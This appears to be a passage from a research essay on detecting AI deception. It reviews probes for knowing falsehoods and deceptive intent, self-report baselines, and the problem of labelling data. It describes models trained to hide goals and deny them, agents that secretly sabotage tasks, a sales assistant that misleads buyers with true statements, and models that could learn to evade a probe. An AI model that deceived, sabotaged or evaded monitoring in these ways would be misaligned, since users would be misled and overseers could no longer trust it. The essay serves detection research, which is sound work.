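Hollinsworth and colleagues restrict their probes to what they call knowing falsehoods. A transcript contains one if the final reply asserts a statement the model believes is false. They count the model as believing something if the context clearly establishes it, if the model says it when they remove the pressure to lie, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. "It has never been in a collision" is not a knowing falsehood, because the model does not believe it is false.

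They chose this target because definitions of deception usually involve intent, which is hard to establish. It also makes labelling easier, because anyone can tell from the transcript whether a reply contradicts a document in the prompt, and the same example works for every model. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, which would have been very hard to collect if each label had required a judgement about intent. They argue that detecting falsehoods still catches many of the behaviours developers most want to catch.

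Their method also suggests a way to detect misleading truths. After an agent acts, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and compare the probe's scores for the two. An agent that has secretly sabotaged a task may have said nothing false, but answering "No" would be a lie. On a set of sabotage tests, the best probes separated harmful steps from innocent ones with an AUROC of 98.7%.

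A developer could ask the car seller's assistant, "Does the buyer now have an accurate picture of the car's condition?" and fill in "Yes" as its reply. That reply is a knowing falsehood if the buyer hasn't heard about the flood, but true if they have. A falsehood probe might therefore catch the earlier misleading answer without a listener-belief readout. Asking "Did you respond truthfully?" would not work, because the assistant can honestly say yes.

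Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't try questions about what a user believes. These questions would also have the timing problem described earlier, but this problem matters less to a developer who only wants to stop misleading replies.

Even the probe may be unnecessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. As a baseline, they asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the admitting and denying answers. This self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most flexible probe. A model can deny lying every time but give the denial a slightly lower probability when it has lied, which is enough to rank its answers. Self-report did less well on sabotage, where the best probe for each agent flagged more of the harmful steps at a 1% false-positive rate.

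Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, are more pessimistic about trained deception. They built 13 models that held a hidden belief and denied it, and confirmed the belief by reading the models' written reasoning. Three detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie. On the trained models, these fell to 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

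Seven of the eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested came from this study, and their probes reached AUROCs of 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight. More training data may explain the improvement. But balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, so some of the earlier detectors may have ranked the answers reasonably well but used a poorly chosen threshold.

### Probes for deceptive intent

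A probe for intent would need neither a false statement nor a follow-up question. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest. They wrote the same factual statement into the model's reply under both instructions, and the probes learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left the last five tokens out of the training data so that the probes could not rely on whether the statement was true.

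Sixteen of the pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, and two of those kinds are similar to misleading truths. The "trick" instruction is to give information about a related subject, "creating a misleading impression without lying". The "partial truth" instruction is to omit important details.

Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. On ten test sets, probes using a standard honest-or-dishonest pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and those using the best single pair, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted pairs for each set gave 0.797.

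That last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner using its results on the same data. When they chose the winner on half of a test set and checked it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated tests for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching a probe to the kind of deception therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

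Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect intent rather than content. The 70.6% figure is weak evidence for this, because the instruction pair would matter just as much if the probe had learned how an instruction to deceive changes the activations, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Their generated tests include tricks and partial truths, but the deceptive answers again came from a model instructed to deceive. The trick probe was also not very specific, since its scores correlated at 0.84 or above with those of probes for forgery, exaggeration and white lies.

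In one test, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favour protecting the company, even by omitting or downplaying information. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. It could make the same mistake with the car seller, flagging an assistant that is instructed to reassure buyers but tells them about the flood. A probe trained on instructions to lie outright classified the Boeing answer correctly.

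### Why labelled examples are hard to get

To check whether a probe reads intent, researchers need cases where a model definitely intended to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has suitable examples, partly because deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may make its owner think it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone they expected to see through it. An assistant trained on successful sales could mislead customers in either way.

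Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a fictional job, which creates another ambiguity. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written various prompts from a widely used honesty benchmark, it often said an AI safety researcher. Like an actor, a model that thinks it is playing a part may not expect anyone to be deceived.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They think the prompt changed its belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was not lying, and labelling its answer deceptive because it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere would be a mistake.

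None of the usual remedies fully solves these problems. Labels based on a model's written reasoning miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Researchers who train a known belief into a model must still check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test can include only models whose lies someone can already detect in at least one setting. Looking for falsehoods instead of deception avoids the question of intent, but the uncertainty about roleplay and changing beliefs remains.

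### Whether an intent probe would be enough

A good intent probe would make the two-belief check much simpler. It would need only one reading from one conversation, and nobody would have to choose a proposition or an alternative statement. It would also measure intent, which the induced gap can't establish, so it would not flag the form-filling assistant that foresees a false belief but does not intend it. Most importantly, it would not depend on the listener-belief readout, which is currently the weakest part of the check.

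Smith and colleagues note that a deception detector can only generalise if different deceptions share some internal mechanism in the model. People under interrogation are often stressed when they lie, but models may have no equivalent. Models are more likely to regularly use information about what a listener knows, since they also need it to be helpful, but the evidence that they keep this information up to date is mixed.

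The listener's belief is also easier to label than the assistant's intent. A developer can choose whether the buyer in a conversation has read the flood report, but has no such control over what the assistant intends. In simple conversations where the assistant clearly understands who has read what, the buyer's knowledge is a reasonable guide to what the assistant expects the buyer to believe. Intent labels would have to come from instructing the assistant to deceive, and a probe trained on them may learn only to detect those instructions.

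The two methods also give a developer different information. An intent score of 0.9 is a reason to investigate, while an induced gap for "the car is undamaged" identifies the false belief, so the developer can correct it. A developer who wants to stop every foreseeably misleading reply would need something like the induced gap even if intent probes worked perfectly. A working intent probe would be better for a developer who only wants to catch deliberate deception, but nobody has yet shown that such a probe works on misleading truths a model chose itself.

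### The missing test

None of these studies varies only what the listener knows while keeping the facts and the words the same. That comparison would test the check most directly, because the same true sentence misleads one buyer and is harmless to another.

Suppose the assistant has a water-damage report for the car and a service record that doesn't mention the flood. A log in the prompt shows that the buyer opened one document and another customer opened the other. Swapping the two names changes what the buyer knows without changing how often any word appears, so a classifier based on word counts would do no better than chance. Both versions also mention the flood equally often, which avoids the uneven reminder in the insider-trading experiment.

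The induced gaps in the table use the earlier invented numbers for the trusting buyer, with silence as the alternative. The assistant says "It has never been in a collision" in every case.

| Water-damage report | Document the buyer opened | Does the answer mislead? | Expected induced gap for "undamaged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood damage | Service record | Yes | 0.37 |
| Flood damage | Water-damage report | No | About 0 |
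| No damage | Service record | No | −0.37 |

The last row is a control. Without it, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the buyer had opened the water-damage report. A full test would need several hundred scenarios about topics such as houses, medicines and software, with some topics kept entirely out of the training data.

If the researcher writes the model's answer, the words are identical in every version, but the model hasn't chosen them. This would be an unfair test of an intent probe, because there might be no intention to detect. A second part of the test should therefore let the model answer freely many times, and keep scenarios where it gives the same narrow answer to informed and uninformed buyers. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly sampled up to 16 answers per prompt to get an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question.

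The check should compete with at least four simpler methods:

- A strong language model reads the whole conversation, including the log, and judges whether the answer will mislead the buyer.
- The assistant answers the same question about itself, scored by the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- A falsehood probe scores the written-in claim that the buyer has an accurate picture of the car.
- Intent probes, trained on instructions to trick or to tell partial truths, score the original answer.

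The first of these could be hard to beat, because the log records who opened what. The test also needs cases where the text alone does not show whether the answer is misleading, to find out whether activations add anything. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents in which every customer receives the water-damage report before enquiring, and another on documents in which customers never receive it. Both copies would then give the same answer in the same conversation, with no log. A method that uses only the text must give both copies the same score, but the answer is misleading only when it comes from the copy that expects the buyer not to have the report.

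Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar with lies. Two trained models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it, and a probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 99.5%. The researcher would have to confirm that each copy had learned its belief about customers, preferably from its behavior in other tasks. Cooney and colleagues found this kind of evidence in a model trained to believe that its user was female. The model used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

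Every method should have the same false-positive rate, for example 1% of innocent conversations, with the threshold set on conversations outside the final test. The innocent conversations should include many informed buyers who receive the narrow answer, since these are the hardest to tell from misled buyers. Small mistakes in setting the threshold can change the results a lot. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how an earlier probe study had set its threshold, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

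With 1,000 innocent conversations, a method set to a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 400 misleading conversations, a detection rate near 50% would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points over a simpler method would be very weak evidence of better detection.

### What would count for or against the check

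The strongest result for the readout would be to catch at least ten percentage points more misleading answers than every simpler method, on topics absent from its training data, and also to distinguish the two trained copies using activations from before any follow-up question. That would be good evidence that the readout measures something the model expects of its listener that the text alone doesn't reveal. The result might not hold if a developer then trained a model against the readout, because the model could learn to lower the score while still misleading people.

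If the check did only as well as the language model that reads the conversation, it could still be worth using because probes take much less compute to run. If self-report or the falsehood probe did as well as the check on every part of the test, including the trained copies, a developer would do better to ask the follow-up question. And if an intent probe did as well as the check on answers the models had chosen themselves, developers wouldn't need the listener-belief readout to catch deliberate deception.

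The idea would be damaged most if the readout hardly changed when the buyer and the other customer swapped documents, even though the assistant could correctly say who had read what. The readout would then be responding to someone knowing about the flood, whether or not that person was the buyer. Failure on the trained copies would be harder to interpret, because a copy might have learned what customers usually receive but not used this when it answered. There would then have been no expectation for the readout to find.
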